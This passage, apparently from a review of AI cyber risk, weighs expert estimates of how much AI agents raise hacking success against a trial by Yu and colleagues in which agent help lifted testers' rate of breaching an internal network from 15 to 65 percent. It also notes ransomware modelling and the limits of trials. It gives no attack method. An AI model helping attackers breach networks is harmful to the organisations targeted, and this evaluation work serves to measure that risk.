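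Some real gains may be much larger than the simulated experts estimated. They expected the chance of getting in to rise only from 60 to 66 percent. In Yu and colleagues' trial, help from an agent raised the share of testers who reached the internal network from 15 to 65 percent, a difference large enough to detect with 20 people in each group. The trial suggests that the estimate is too low for current agents or for better-defended networks, but doesn't prove it wrong, because the targets, attackers and AI tools were different. A 15 percent success rate can also grow by a much larger factor than a 60 percent one.

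SaferAI's ransomware models suggest the opposite, with a clear rise in successful attacks on small companies and only a modest one on large, better-defended companies. Running the same trial on a weakly and a strongly defended network would help settle this. Murray and colleagues agree that controlled trials would be better evidence than expert estimates, but they point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of the most capable states' hackers, and that a trial can test only existing AI.
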